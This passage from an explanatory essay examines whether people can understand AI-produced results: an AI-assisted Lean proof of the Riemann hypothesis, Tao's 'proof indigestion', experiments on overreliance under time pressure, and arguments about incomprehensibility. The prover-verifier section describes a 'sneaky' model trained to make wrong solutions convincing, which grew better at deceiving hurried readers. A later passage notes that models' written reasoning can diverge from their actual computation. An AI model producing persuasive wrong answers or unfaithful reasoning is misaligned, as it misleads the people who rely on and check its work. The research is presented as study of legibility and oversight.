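Most of the original length was waste, and Alpöge described his code as "full of garbage". But the savings soon stopped. By 27 November contributors had merged more than 2,000 further changes into the readable edition, yet it had grown slightly, to 480,238 lines. The number of definitions and theorems on which the final result depends had fallen by only 1.5%. Dehaye, a mathematician who once worked on the zeta function, thinks further progress will take a new idea rather than more tidying. Two days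 is a short time to judge by, but the lack of further savings is consistent with the remaining length coming from the argument itself.

### What people have read and what AI wrote

No person has read the whole original, and the table shows that AI systems wrote most of the texts meant to explain it. A mathematician who directs an AI to write such a text may check every page or very few. So although a 265-page exposition existed by 22 November, people may not have understood all of it by then.

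In the Navier–Stokes proof, the manuscript and the Lean code turned out to contain different arguments. Torres points out that the Riemann release avoided this problem because it had no manuscript. Every exposition of the proof brings the risk back, since Lean has checked only the code.

Two of the projects reduce this risk. Adriazola's account states exactly which steps are taken on trust. Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive map that links the proof line by line to the Lean code, so a sceptical reader can look up what the computer checked. Both features save a specialist from spending a week on a paragraph that matches nothing in the proof, though they don't make the mathematics easier.

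People reading the proof closely have also begun to ask questions that did not matter for checking it. Dehaye notes that the shortened proof relies at one point on a positive number that it never computes. Lean accepts this because the argument needs only that such a number exists. Mathematicians want to know its value because it might show how this part of the proof connects with older theory.

There is still little evidence that people understand the proof as a whole. On 24 November Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Defector reported that some Fields medallists were starting to understand it by 2 December, but did not name them or say how much they understood. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

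Within ten days, the company Axiom extended the method to zeta functions for whole families of number systems, though the result still depends on three published theorems that nobody has yet formalized in Lean as part of it. This is weaker evidence than it seems that people understand the proof. Applying a reason to a new problem is half of what comprehension requires, but Axiom builds AI for mathematics. If its systems did most of the work, the extension shows that the method can be reused, but not that any person can explain why it works.

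### A readable proof that failed

On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford coincidentally posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who claimed to have proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis without AI. Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft.

A group of about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the whole argument depends on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, which means Masullo had in effect assumed what he set out to prove.

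Experts had read a human proof for months without settling whether it was right, while a day of computing settled that question for a proof that nobody could read. That counts against treating readability as a sign of truth. But because the human proof was readable, the group could state its flaw in one sentence once they had found it, and any number theorist could see why it was fatal.

### How far outside human reasoning is it?

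The proof seems to be made largely of existing mathematics. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist, told Quanta Magazine that it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Torres reports that Tao, on a first look, saw in it much of arithmetic geometry and of the Langlands program, a set of conjectures and theorems that links number theory to automorphic forms. Dehaye was shocked that it used so many of the ideas he had worked with. The experts who have to read the proof were therefore trained on its components, unlike the Go professionals who looked at AlphaGo's openings.

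Tao's prediction in March allowed for either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between old areas. If Alpöge's account holds up, the proof needed only a new connection. This resembles MELVIN's strangest experiment, which combined known parts in a way that specialists had missed for decades. But MELVIN's design had only four crystals, while Alpöge's proof has hundreds of thousands of lines. A number theorist may know every theory in it and still be unable to keep track of how they are used together.

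Zador, who is not a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching far more moves than a person could. In his view, a proof is a path through a vast tree of possible arguments, and an AI trained on the literature of every field can search that tree more widely than any specialist. He used Claude to map five Lean proofs, three by people and two by AI, onto 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof had steps in about 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. Both figures were the highest of the five proofs.

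The map supports the claim about breadth, with some reservations. Software assigned each file to a field based on the file's name and the names of the results in it, and used a cruder method for two of the other proofs. Breadth is also hard to separate from the proof's length and subject, since number theory borrows from many other fields. And breadth is not evidence of brute force. Deep Blue examined enormous numbers of positions with fairly simple rules, whereas the timeline of the Riemann proof describes six weeks in which Alpöge and Claude kept changing their approach, with a specialist choosing the direction. A proper comparison would need the number of failed attempts behind the proof, which nobody has published.

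Alpöge, by contrast, thinks that "any real difficulty is an indication our setup is just dumb at the moment", meaning that mathematicians still lack the right concepts. If so, the proof may be long because it expresses a simple idea in unsuitable language, and better definitions could make it teachable in an ordinary graduate course. Otherwise, it may stay long however well people understand its parts. Only attempts to simplify the proof can settle this, and they have been under way for less than two weeks.

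### Tao's case for digestion

Three months before the release, Tao warned of almost exactly this situation in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), which was based on a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians. He wrote that somebody might soon verify a proof of a major result without any human understanding the proof well enough to explain it.

Tao argues that mathematicians want to solve problems, but also to develop theories, train students and understand the world. These goals used to go together, because a person who solved a hard problem usually invented a technique on the way, which others then learned and taught. The number of solved problems was therefore a reasonable measure of overall progress. Tao thinks AI will break this link through Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. A company that can win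 headlines by solving famous problems has little reason to also develop new techniques and train students.

He then divides the work on a problem into five stages:

1. Somebody generates a proof.
2. Somebody verifies it.
3. Somebody writes a clear exposition.
4. Other mathematicians publish, accept and use the result.
5. The field absorbs it into textbooks, with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

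AI has made the first two stages much faster, so results pile up waiting for the later stages. Tao calls this proof indigestion. He wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for digestion, which means turning a correct result into one that specialists can explain, teach and reuse. His rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He considers a proof that nobody can explain incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

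Tao thinks digestion takes more than better prose. A human author tends to leave traces of what was hard, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, which show the reader where to slow down. An AI can polish these traces away and produce a text that is hard to learn from even though it is quick to follow. As a young man, Tao struggled angrily through Jean Bourgain's famously difficult papers, and he says this is how he learned to think like Bourgain.

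On 20 November Tao applied the idea to three results that had come out that day. He ranked first a readable proof that a fluid without viscosity can blow up with no outside force, second a readable but incomplete proof of the same for the Navier–Stokes equations, and last the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean. Ranking them by verification would give a different order. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that the Riemann proof was the best checked of the three within a day or two, whereas nobody had independently checked the new Navier–Stokes proof, and its numerical part had not been released. The Riemann proof was therefore nearly certain to be correct, although it was almost entirely undigested.

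### Objections to Tao's case

Several mathematicians agree with Tao about credit. Liu, who builds AI systems for proving theorems, ranks the people who understand and explain an AI's solution above those who obtained it. In *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, Lehalle (2026) suggests that an explanation should contain the angle the author chose, the intermediate results that stand on their own, the assumptions behind each, and the other problems to which they might apply. A program can extract some of this from Lean code, such as which results depend on which, but it can't as easily identify which ten of the 175,187 files matter to a reader.

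The rule against publishing is harder to defend. If Alpöge had followed it, he would have kept the proof to himself until he could lecture on it, perhaps for a year or more. Because he released the code, Sernau, Rubinstein, Adriazola and hundreds of others could start trying to understand the proof that week, and number theorists could stop looking for a counterexample. Granville and Conrad fairly complain that he left the hardest work to other people, but that hardly justifies keeping a correct theorem secret, though it does justify giving him less credit.

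Shing-Tung Yau, another Fields medallist, told a Chinese newspaper that physicists, chemists and biologists often find a result first and work out the reasons slowly, and that mathematicians may now do the same, according to HK01's *黎曼猜想迎突破 丘成桐稱震動全世界*. If so, "incomplete" is a harsh word for a normal stage of research. But the comparison is limited, because an unexplained measurement gives a physicist something new to explain, whereas most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis and valued the problem mainly for what they hoped to learn by solving it.

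*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) raises a different objection, that Tao's stages begin only once a claim exists and so leave out how people think of claims worth proving. This omission didn't matter for the Riemann hypothesis, which was stated 167 years before it was proved, but it could matter a great deal for future mathematics. Defector argues that mathematicians form new conjectures while struggling with old ones, and may form fewer if AI settles the old ones without that struggle. Mathematicians would then have to get new ideas from digesting finished proofs instead of from searching for them, and nobody knows whether they can.

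Tao wants mathematicians to give more credit for exposition, but he also expects AI to become considerably better at it. Within ten days of the release, AI systems had written most of the expositions of the Riemann proof. If mathematicians start to give prizes for expositions, people can use AI to produce those in bulk too, and Goodhart's law will apply to them as it did to proofs. Tao's essay only partly anticipates this problem. He says that exposition can be over-optimised, and his test of an expert-level talk is harder to cheat, at least if the audience asks questions. By that test, no one had publicly digested the proof by 2 December.

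## Experiments with readers who have little time

Mathematicians can take years to digest the Riemann proof because nothing urgent depends on it. A police officer at a crime scene, one of the people on NIST's chart of time and detail, has to act within minutes. If she cannot finish an explanation, the part she has read might help her spot a wrong answer, or it might only make her more willing to accept one. Several groups of researchers have tested this, mostly by paying people online to solve puzzles with an AI's help. The answers were not novel solutions, and the researchers knew them in advance, so they could count how often people accepted a wrong answer, which nobody could do for move 37.

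### What makes an explanation slow to use

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested which features of an explanation slow readers down. The tasks involved the meals and medicines of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each explanation was a list of rules about one alien, such as which kinds of food it wants when it is calm and the weather is sunny. Participants saw some facts about the alien and then had to choose a meal that fitted the rules, say whether a suggested meal fitted them, or say whether the verdict on a meal would change if one of the facts changed.

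The researchers ran three experiments with recipes and three with medicines, and recruited 150 people for each experiment. They analysed data from only 367 of the 900 people, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who could already follow such rules. The table gives the average extra time for correct answers.

| Change to the explanation | Medicines | Recipes |
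|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more item in each line's conclusion | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more new concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Defining the concepts separately by name | 13.0 seconds | 7.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of each condition | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

A new concept here is a combination of conditions that the rules use more than once, for example "windy or snowing". Going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added only eight or nine. The effect of repetition was not statistically significant, although designers of such rule lists had put a lot of effort into avoiding it. (Lage and colleagues write that length had a significant effect only for recipes, but by their own p-values it was only for medicines.)

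Readers were slower when the researchers defined a concept on its own line and then used its name than when the researchers wrote it out in full wherever it applied. Each question was about a different alien, so readers had to absorb every definition and had almost no chance to reuse it. A name could still save time for someone who uses it for a month, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the idea that a player of the Island Game who treats "two pairs" as a single idea has less to learn.

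The ranking of these features isn't settled. In a forerunner of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), extra lines added more time than anything else. Separate definitions slowed readers in that study too, by about 12 to 15 seconds.

None of the changes had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy first and speed second, so harder explanations made them slower rather than less accurate. Accuracy was much lower in pilot studies with a time limit, because people preferred giving some answer to giving none as time ran out. A reader with a deadline will therefore probably make more mistakes when an explanation is difficult.

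Participants took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about what would happen if a fact changed than to choose a meal, and they made more mistakes. These questions come closest to testing comprehension, but a participant could answer all of them without knowing why an alien wants grains on a sunny day.

### The cost of checking

Most earlier experiments had found that explanations do not reduce *overreliance*, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) suggested that this is because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If checking the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, they have no new reason to check. Explanations should therefore reduce overreliance only when they make checking take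 much less effort.

In a test with mazes, participants had to say which of four exits a path from the start would reach. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot studies (83.5%). Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, this path went through a wall.

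The first study had 340 participants and used mazes 10, 25 or 50 squares wide. The drawn path made no clear difference in the small mazes, as the researchers had predicted, or in the medium ones, where they had expected it to help. It reduced overreliance in the large mazes, with an estimated effect of 1.74 (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76). If this is a difference in log-odds, as is usual for a yes-or-no outcome, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were almost six times as high without the path. But each person who worked on large mazes saw only three wrong suggestions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

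Another 170 people got the same path in words (left, up, right and so on). They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the drawing, and about as many as people who had no explanation. The two explanations contained the same information and were equally accurate. But people who got the words had to trace every step through the maze themselves, and apparently many did not.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried making the errors obvious. In one version the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this never accepted a wrong answer. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that can detect when the path crosses a wall could simply withhold the wrong answer.

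Two further studies looked at the benefits of checking. In the first, 114 people overrelied on the AI less when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. In the second, 76 people could choose to solve a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits, or an easier version with an explanation for fewer credits. They gave up about 19 more credits for a drawn path than for a written one. The difference was worth about two cents, but it supports the view that people notice how much work an explanation saves them.

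No one in these studies had a deadline, but in most of them people earned a fixed $4 however long they took, so checking lowered their hourly pay. The bigger limitation is that every wrong answer had a visible flaw. A specialist reading the Navier–Stokes manuscript has no such flaw to look for, and checking one of its estimates may take her nearly as long as proving it. By the logic of the maze studies, she would then have little reason to check it unless a lot depended on the result.

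### Explanations that let people verify an answer

Fok and Weld (2023) generalize this in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. They look for cases where a person and an AI do better together than either would alone, and classify 29 tasks from earlier studies.

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Tasks | Did people with the AI beat both alone? |
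|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | Yes, in all five |
| No | 21 | No, in all 21 |
| No | 3 | Yes, but so did people who saw only the answer and the AI's confidence |

The pattern may be cleaner than the evidence supports. Fok and Weld used their own judgment to decide which explanations allow verification, after the results were public, and this could have biased them toward putting explanations that helped people in the first row. One of the five successes is the maze study, which mainly measured overreliance and found the gain in accuracy in an exploratory analysis.

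Fok and Weld's reasoning is more persuasive than the count. Finding a way through a large maze takes a long search, but anyone can check a path by following it. Similarly, anyone can confirm that 8,051 is not prime by multiplying 83 by 97. Computer scientists call this kind of evidence a certificate. Many systems that judge whether a film review is positive explain their verdict by highlighting the words that influenced it most, but those words may not show whether the verdict is right. In Fok and Weld's example, the reviewer praises the special effects at the start and calls the film terrible at the end. The AI highlights the praise and wrongly judges the review positive, and a reader who looks only at the highlighted words will probably agree.

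Some certificates can settle a question one way but not the other. If a path goes through a wall, that path fails, but another may lead to the exit. To tell which of three exits is nearest, the reader needs to see the shortest path to each, not just a path to one. This matters when discoverers claim that a novel solution is the best, not just that it works. For example, a simulation can show that one of Urania's detector designs beats Voyager, but it can't rule out a better design.

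With good certificates, even a poor AI can be useful. Suppose a person solves 80% of problems alone, and an AI solves only 10%, but she can always recognise when it is right. She accepts those answers and works on the rest herself, so her success rate is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%. This doesn't count the time she spends checking the AI's answers, nine in ten of which are wrong. If each check took more than a tenth as long as solving a problem, she would spend more time in total than without the AI.

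Fok and Weld think that explanation accuracy hardly matters for a single decision, because a false account of how the AI found a path does no harm if the path works. On this view, the Lean code was the most useful explanation of the Riemann proof for anyone who needed to rely on the theorem that week, even though nobody could read it all. Fok and Weld limit their claim to decisions and accept that explanations may have other uses, such as teaching people something new, so the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles are not a counterexample.

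### A reader with five minutes

Suppose pressure is rising in a chemical plant, and an AI recommends a valve setting that no engineer would have tried. The engineer on duty has five minutes to accept or reject it. She would need eight minutes to follow the explanation but only three to test the setting in a reliable simulator.

She should run the simulator. If the AI is right 80% of the time, accepting its advice without a check gives her an 80% chance of a good outcome. Running the simulator tells her whether this is one of the 20% of cases where the AI is wrong, and if it is, she still has two minutes to shut down the plant. If she reads the explanation instead, she will be five eighths of the way through when she has to decide, and she will have verified nothing. The part she remembers could also mislead her, as in the Island Game, where people did worse after studying a correct rule.

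Other numbers give other answers.

| Time she has | Time to follow the explanation | Time for the direct check | What she can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 8 minutes | 3 minutes | Run the check |
| 5 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 minutes | Neither, so she has to go by the AI's past record |
| 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 6 minutes | Read the explanation |
| 10 minutes | 8 minutes | 3 minutes | Either one, but the check is faster |
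| 11 minutes | 8 minutes | 3 minutes | Both |

In the third row, the explanation becomes useful for the decision, but only if reading it shows her whether the setting is right. An explanation that merely sounds convincing would take four of her five minutes without helping her decide.

An explanation can also help by shortening the check. Let c be the time for the direct check, e the time to read the explanation, and r the time for whatever checking remains afterwards. The explanation speeds up her decision if

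e + r < c,

and it helps her today only if e + r also fits into the time she has. In the original example e is 8 and c is 3, so no improvement in what the explanation contains could make it worth reading first. Now suppose that a full simulation takes 12 minutes. A note that takes one minute to read points out that the new setting affects only one tank, and she can simulate that tank in three. Then e + r = 4, and she can decide in time, provided she can see from the plant's layout that the note is true. The drawn path in a large maze works like this note.

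The eight-minute explanation may still be worth reading once the emergency is over. If it lets her judge similar settings in one minute instead of three, she makes up the eight minutes after four cases. This is the best argument for giving explanations to busy people, but it depends on the same kind of problem coming back.

In the second row, she can verify nothing, and Fok and Weld argue that accepting the answer may then be the right policy. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, she should follow the AI. Doing so is sensible even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong, though most experiments would count that as overreliance. However, the AI's accuracy is harder to know for a novel solution. How well it did on ordinary valve settings may be a poor guide to how well it does on a setting that no engineer would have tried.

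### Decisions against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues adapted the alien medicine puzzles and added on-screen timers. In one puzzle, the alien is thirsty and vomiting and has bloating, a migraine and brain fog. The AI recommends tranquillisers, citing low blood pressure. To check this, a participant has to find the rule that brain fog leads to low blood pressure, then the rule that low blood pressure with a migraine, thirst and bloating calls for tranquillisers.

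The explanation saves her some searching but does not show that tranquillisers are the best choice. The rules also allow vitamins, which would treat fewer of the symptoms. Participants scored 1 for the best medicine, 0.5 for a correct one that was not the best, and 0 for a wrong one. The AI recommended these 60%, 20% and 20% of the time, so its average score was 0.70.

One timer showed the time left in the session, and another counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle. People could take longer, so they were under time pressure but had no real deadline.

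In the first experiment, 159 people worked in five-minute blocks, alternately with and without timers. Among those who saw the AI's recommendation and explanation at the start of each puzzle, overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, not a significant difference. But people who had worked with timers once stayed fast after the timers were removed, which made the two conditions hard to compare. So in the second experiment the researchers gave each of 316 people a single 20-minute session, either with timers or without.

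| Help from the AI | Average score (no timers, timers) | Seconds per puzzle (no timers, timers) | Overreliance (no timers, timers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66, 0.51 | 86, 44 | – |
| Recommendation and explanation at the start | 0.77, 0.74 | 76, 41 | 41%, 59% |
| Recommendation and explanation after a first answer | 0.79, 0.76 | 79, 55 | 36%, 44% |

This time the increase from 41% to 59% was significant. The average score still fell by only 0.03, compared with 0.15 for people without help, because the AI was usually right. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that showing the recommendation at the start gives the best combination of speed and accuracy under time pressure.

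The help looks less valuable when compared with accepting every recommendation unread, which would have scored about 0.70 in a few seconds per puzzle. With the timers on, participants spent an average of 41 seconds and scored only 0.04 more. Someone with patients waiting may have better uses for that time, unless the mistakes she catches are serious.

The average does not show how much participants differed. Swaroop and colleagues split them into a half that overrelied on the AI more and a half that overrelied less. The half that overrelied less did better than both the AI alone and people without help. This is partly true by definition, since someone who accepts fewer wrong answers will tend to score higher. But much the same result appeared when the researchers sorted people by their overreliance in the first ten minutes and scored them on the last ten. In an exploratory analysis of hard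 puzzles done under time pressure, the group that overrelied more scored 55% when the recommendation came first and 70% when they had to slow down and answer before seeing it.

No group saw the recommendation without the explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanation made people more or less careful. Its result also differs from that of an earlier study by Cao and colleagues, which Swaroop and colleagues discuss. In that study, people gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. When they had less time for the last step, they usually relied on the AI less. People who run out of time may keep whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own, which would explain both results.

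### Training a model to write solutions that a weaker one can check

The studies above took the AI's answers as given and varied what people saw with them. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI instead trained a language model to write solutions that are easier to check, using models from the GPT-4 family. They call solutions *legible* to people if people accept the correct ones but not wrong ones that look similar.

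They started from a problem with ordinary training. When they rewarded a model only for correct final answers to school mathematics problems, it solved more of them, but its solutions looked very different from human ones, and people with limited time found them hard to judge. To counter this, they trained two models against each other:

1. A smaller model, the *verifier*, learns to estimate how likely a written solution is to be correct. It learns from right and wrong solutions to problems whose answers the researchers already have.
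2. A larger model, the *prover*, writes solutions to a separate set of problems. Each time, a random instruction tells it to be either "helpful" or "sneaky".
3. The helpful prover earns a reward for a correct solution, and more if the verifier finds it convincing. The sneaky prover earns a reward for a wrong solution, and again more if the verifier finds it convincing.
4. The verifier trains again, now with the new solutions included, and the cycle repeats.

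Let v be the verifier's score, between 0 and 1. One simple reward that meets the paper's conditions is 1 + v if the solution fits the prover's role and 0 if it does not. A helpful prover then gets 1.9 for a correct solution that scores 0.9, 1.3 for a correct but obscure one that scores 0.3, and 0 for a wrong one, however convincing. Any correct solution therefore gets a higher reward than any wrong one, and a clearer correct solution gets a higher reward than an obscure one.

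The sneaky prover is meant to make the verifier more reliable. Without it, the verifier might learn to accept solutions because they are laid out tidily. Once the sneaky prover writes tidy solutions with a hidden error, the verifier has to check the steps, and the helpful prover does better if it writes out every step.

Kirchner and colleagues also analyse an idealised version of this game, in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the provers respond as well as they can. They prove that a stable outcome exists exactly when the helpful prover is always right and always convincing, and no prover can get a wrong solution past the verifier. The proof assumes that a prover could be any function from problems to solutions. Real models are more limited, so in practice the researchers aimed only for these conditions to hold at a high rate.

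As training progressed, people working under a time limit judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately. This surprised the researchers because the provers had been trained to satisfy a small model, not a human reader. But the same people judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately, because its errors became more subtle. Training for legibility therefore also produced a model better at deceiving someone in a hurry. The researchers knew which role the prover was playing, but a user who gets a clear solution from an unfamiliar system can't be sure. Tao's concern about false proofs that read well applies here too.

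Training for legibility also limited the gain in accuracy. The helpful prover solved more problems than the model the researchers started from, but fewer than the one they trained only for correct answers. They call this loss a *legibility tax*. It shrank in later rounds but did not disappear. Krenn and his colleagues made a similar trade when they chose to explain the smaller detector design, which had half the sensitivity.

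Other attempts to help hurried judges have had mixed results. Kirchner and colleagues cite an experiment by Parrish and colleagues in which listening to two human debaters did not make judges with limited time more accurate. In a later experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Much of this research uses questions about a story that the debaters can quote. A judge can check a quotation quickly, but not most steps in a long proof.

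School mathematics is much easier than the proofs of 2026, and most adults could have solved the school problems themselves with more time. The method also needs an answer key to decide which solutions to reward, and there is usually none for a novel solution. Lean or a physics simulator could sometimes replace the key, but the reader could then use the same tool to check the result and would only need help understanding why it works. This training does not reward that help. A model could earn the full reward for a proof that is easy to check line by line but never states the main idea.

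### Reasoning that people recognise

Language models now often write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives readers something to check. In *Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that in many important decisions an AI should reason as its users would and report that reasoning truthfully. They expect familiar reasoning to be easier for people to follow, but acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly.

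Researchers asked 150 people in the United States to imagine AI systems that were equally accurate but reasoned in different ways. About 87% could think of situations in which they would prefer a system that reasons like a thoughtful person, and one gave proving theorems as an example. In 5 of 16 areas, including bail decisions and military targeting, a significant majority preferred such a system. For weather forecasts, many people had no preference.

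The survey measured what people want, not how well or how fast they decide. It also assumed equal accuracy, which is least likely to hold for novel solutions, since a system may find them because it does not reason as people do. AlphaZero's bishop move to g5 looked unnatural to a grandmaster, and a program limited to natural moves might have missed the queen sacrifice that followed. Requiring human-like reasoning could therefore make a system worse at finding such solutions.

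The reasoning a language model writes down also often differs from the computation that produced its answer, according to 2025 work by Barez and colleagues that Keswani and colleagues cite. Fok and Weld point out that this may not matter for a single decision if the reader can check the written argument on its own. It matters more to someone who receives a hundred answers a day and has time to check ten. She has to guess where the system is likely to fail, and a false account of how it reasons could mislead her about which answers to check.

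## Whether some solutions can never be understood

The engineer in the chemical plant had too little time, but with three more minutes she could have followed the explanation. Whether more time would always help, as NIST assumed, depends on which of three claims is true of a solution:

- It takes a long time to understand.
- No single person can understand all of it, though several people together might.
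- No human could ever understand it, however long they tried.

Only the last of these, which is close to what Humphreys calls essential opacity, would make NIST wrong about a solution. It is also the hardest to establish, because someone who has failed to understand a solution may still understand it later.

### Yampolskiy's argument

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the last claim is true of some decisions by a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any person. For these decisions, he thinks, no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

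1. A neural network's decision depends on all its inputs and weights, of which there may be billions. An explanation that leaves some out is not fully accurate.
2. An explanation that includes them all is just a copy of the network. A useful explanation has to be shorter without losing anything relevant, and some decisions cannot be shortened in this way.
3. Ideally, an explanation would prove that the decision is correct, as when a chess program justifies giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. But some proofs are too long for anyone to survey, and some true statements have no proof.
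4. Some concepts take more intelligence and memory to understand than any human has.

Yampolskiy illustrates the first step with a lender whose network uses 100 facts about each applicant. He says an explanation that mentions only the two most important is inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and could have changed the decision.

Sometimes they could not have. Suppose the lender adds up points and approves any total above zero. An applicant gets 40 points for her income and loses 10 for her debts, and each of the other 98 facts can add or subtract at most 0.1. Together they can cost her at most 9.8 points, so she ends up with at least 20.2. Her income and debts are then a complete reason for the approval, though not a complete account of the calculation. If her income had earned her only 12 points, the other facts could have tipped the decision, and Yampolskiy would be right.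 (Real networks do not simply add up points, which makes it much harder to find out which facts could have mattered.)

He uses a counting argument for the second step. There are eight sequences of three binary digits but only seven shorter ones, including the empty sequence, so no method can shorten all eight and still tell them apart. The same holds for any length, and fewer than one sequence in 500 can be shortened by ten digits or more.

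This is true of sequences in general, but people care about the few that describe something useful, and these may be unusually regular. A commenter in the online discussion *challenge know everything that the best go bot knows about* gives a better reason for pessimism. A Go program may rely on something like a weighted sum of 20,000 features of the board, and those weights need not follow a pattern that anyone could state briefly. If they follow none, people may never fully understand how the program evaluates positions. They might still understand why a particular move works, just as the difference of squares explains the factors of 8,051 even if a program found them by trial division.

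A short description also doesn't guarantee understanding. Anyone can learn the five-step procedure that produces the whole endgame table for queen against rook, but Berliner and Day could not win against it. The same commenter asks what fully understanding such a table would mean, beyond understanding how to build it.

The point that some true statements have no proof comes from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It does little to distinguish people from machines, because an AI that works from the same axioms can't prove those statements either.

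Yampolskiy expects that people could not understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. But modern IQ tests rank people against one another. They set the average at 100 and usually count 15 points as one standard deviation, so a score of 250 would be ten standard deviations above average, which about one in 10²³ people would reach. We would therefore expect nobody to score 250, whether or not some concepts are too hard for people to understand.

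Yampolskiy's point about memory is stronger. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might hold a trillion. Training helps (a chess master, for example, remembers a group of pieces as one item), but nobody knows how far it can go. He also concedes that, in theory, people with infinite time could comprehend what the machine does. His argument therefore supports a limit in practice, which is still serious because people live only about 80 years.

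### Why no formula limits the length of proofs

Mathematicians can make the point about long proofs exact. Take a formal system that can express ordinary arithmetic, whose proofs a program can check, and which proves no false statement about whether a program stops. Suppose someone found a computable formula f such that every provable statement of n symbols has a proof of at most f(n) symbols. A program could then decide whether any statement is provable:

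1. Count the statement's symbols and compute f(n).
2. List every string of up to f(n) symbols.
3. Check whether any of them is a valid proof of the statement.
4. If so, answer "provable". If not, answer "not provable", because a provable statement would have had a proof on the list.

The program might run for longer than the age of the universe, but it would always finish. We could then give it statements of the form "program P eventually stops". If P does stop, a record of its run supplies a proof. If P never stops, the statement is false, so the system doesn't prove it. We could therefore use the program to determine whether any given P stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every P, so there is no such formula f.

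For each n, some proof length is enough for every theorem of n symbols, because there are only finitely many such theorems. But no program can compute such a length for every n, so any computable limit, such as 10ⁿ symbols, is too short for some theorem.

None of this shows that any particular theorem needs a long proof. Nobody can tell from the short statement of the Riemann hypothesis whether its shortest proof fills 50 pages or 5,000. And if a theorem's shortest proof would not fit into all the computers on Earth, even an AI cannot write it down. The relevant proofs are those that a machine can produce but that are too long for a person to read. Someone reading one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need over 16 years to finish the original Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but less than six months to finish the shortened one.

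Length is a poor guide to how hard a proof is to understand. Someone could verify that the first million odd numbers add up to a million squared by doing a million additions. She could instead notice that adding 2n + 1 to n² gives (n + 1)², so each new odd number takes the total from one square to the next. Both methods establish the same fact, but only the second gives her a reason she can use again.

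### Deutsch's case that people can understand anything explicable

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks people can understand anything that has an explanation. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes the main passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). In that passage, he replies to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's.

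Deutsch asks what people are supposed to lack. If they lack speed or memory, they can use computers, as they have long used pencil and paper. If they lack something no computer could supply, then Rees is in effect claiming that part of the world is inexplicable, which Deutsch considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch adds that brains, like computers, can run any program within the limits of their speed and memory. Even if aliens had a special organ for grasping some concept, he argues, it would work by sending and receiving signals. An artificial device could compute the same signals, and a person with that device attached to her brain could grasp the concept too.

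One commenter in the discussion objects that a universal computer needs infinite memory, which no human has, though another replies that people can build more memory when they need it. A third points out that computing something is different from understanding it. He could probably work out an enormous number by following rules if he had an endless notebook and endless time, but he would have nothing to say about the result. Another accepts that a future version of himself with a better brain might understand anything. But that version might be unable to explain it to him now, just as he could not have explained the mathematics of semiconductors to himself in kindergarten.

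This last objection matters most for the NIST claim. If a person would need a better brain to understand an explanation, more time won't be enough. So NIST could be wrong about the people who have to read the explanation, even if Deutsch is right about what humans might become.

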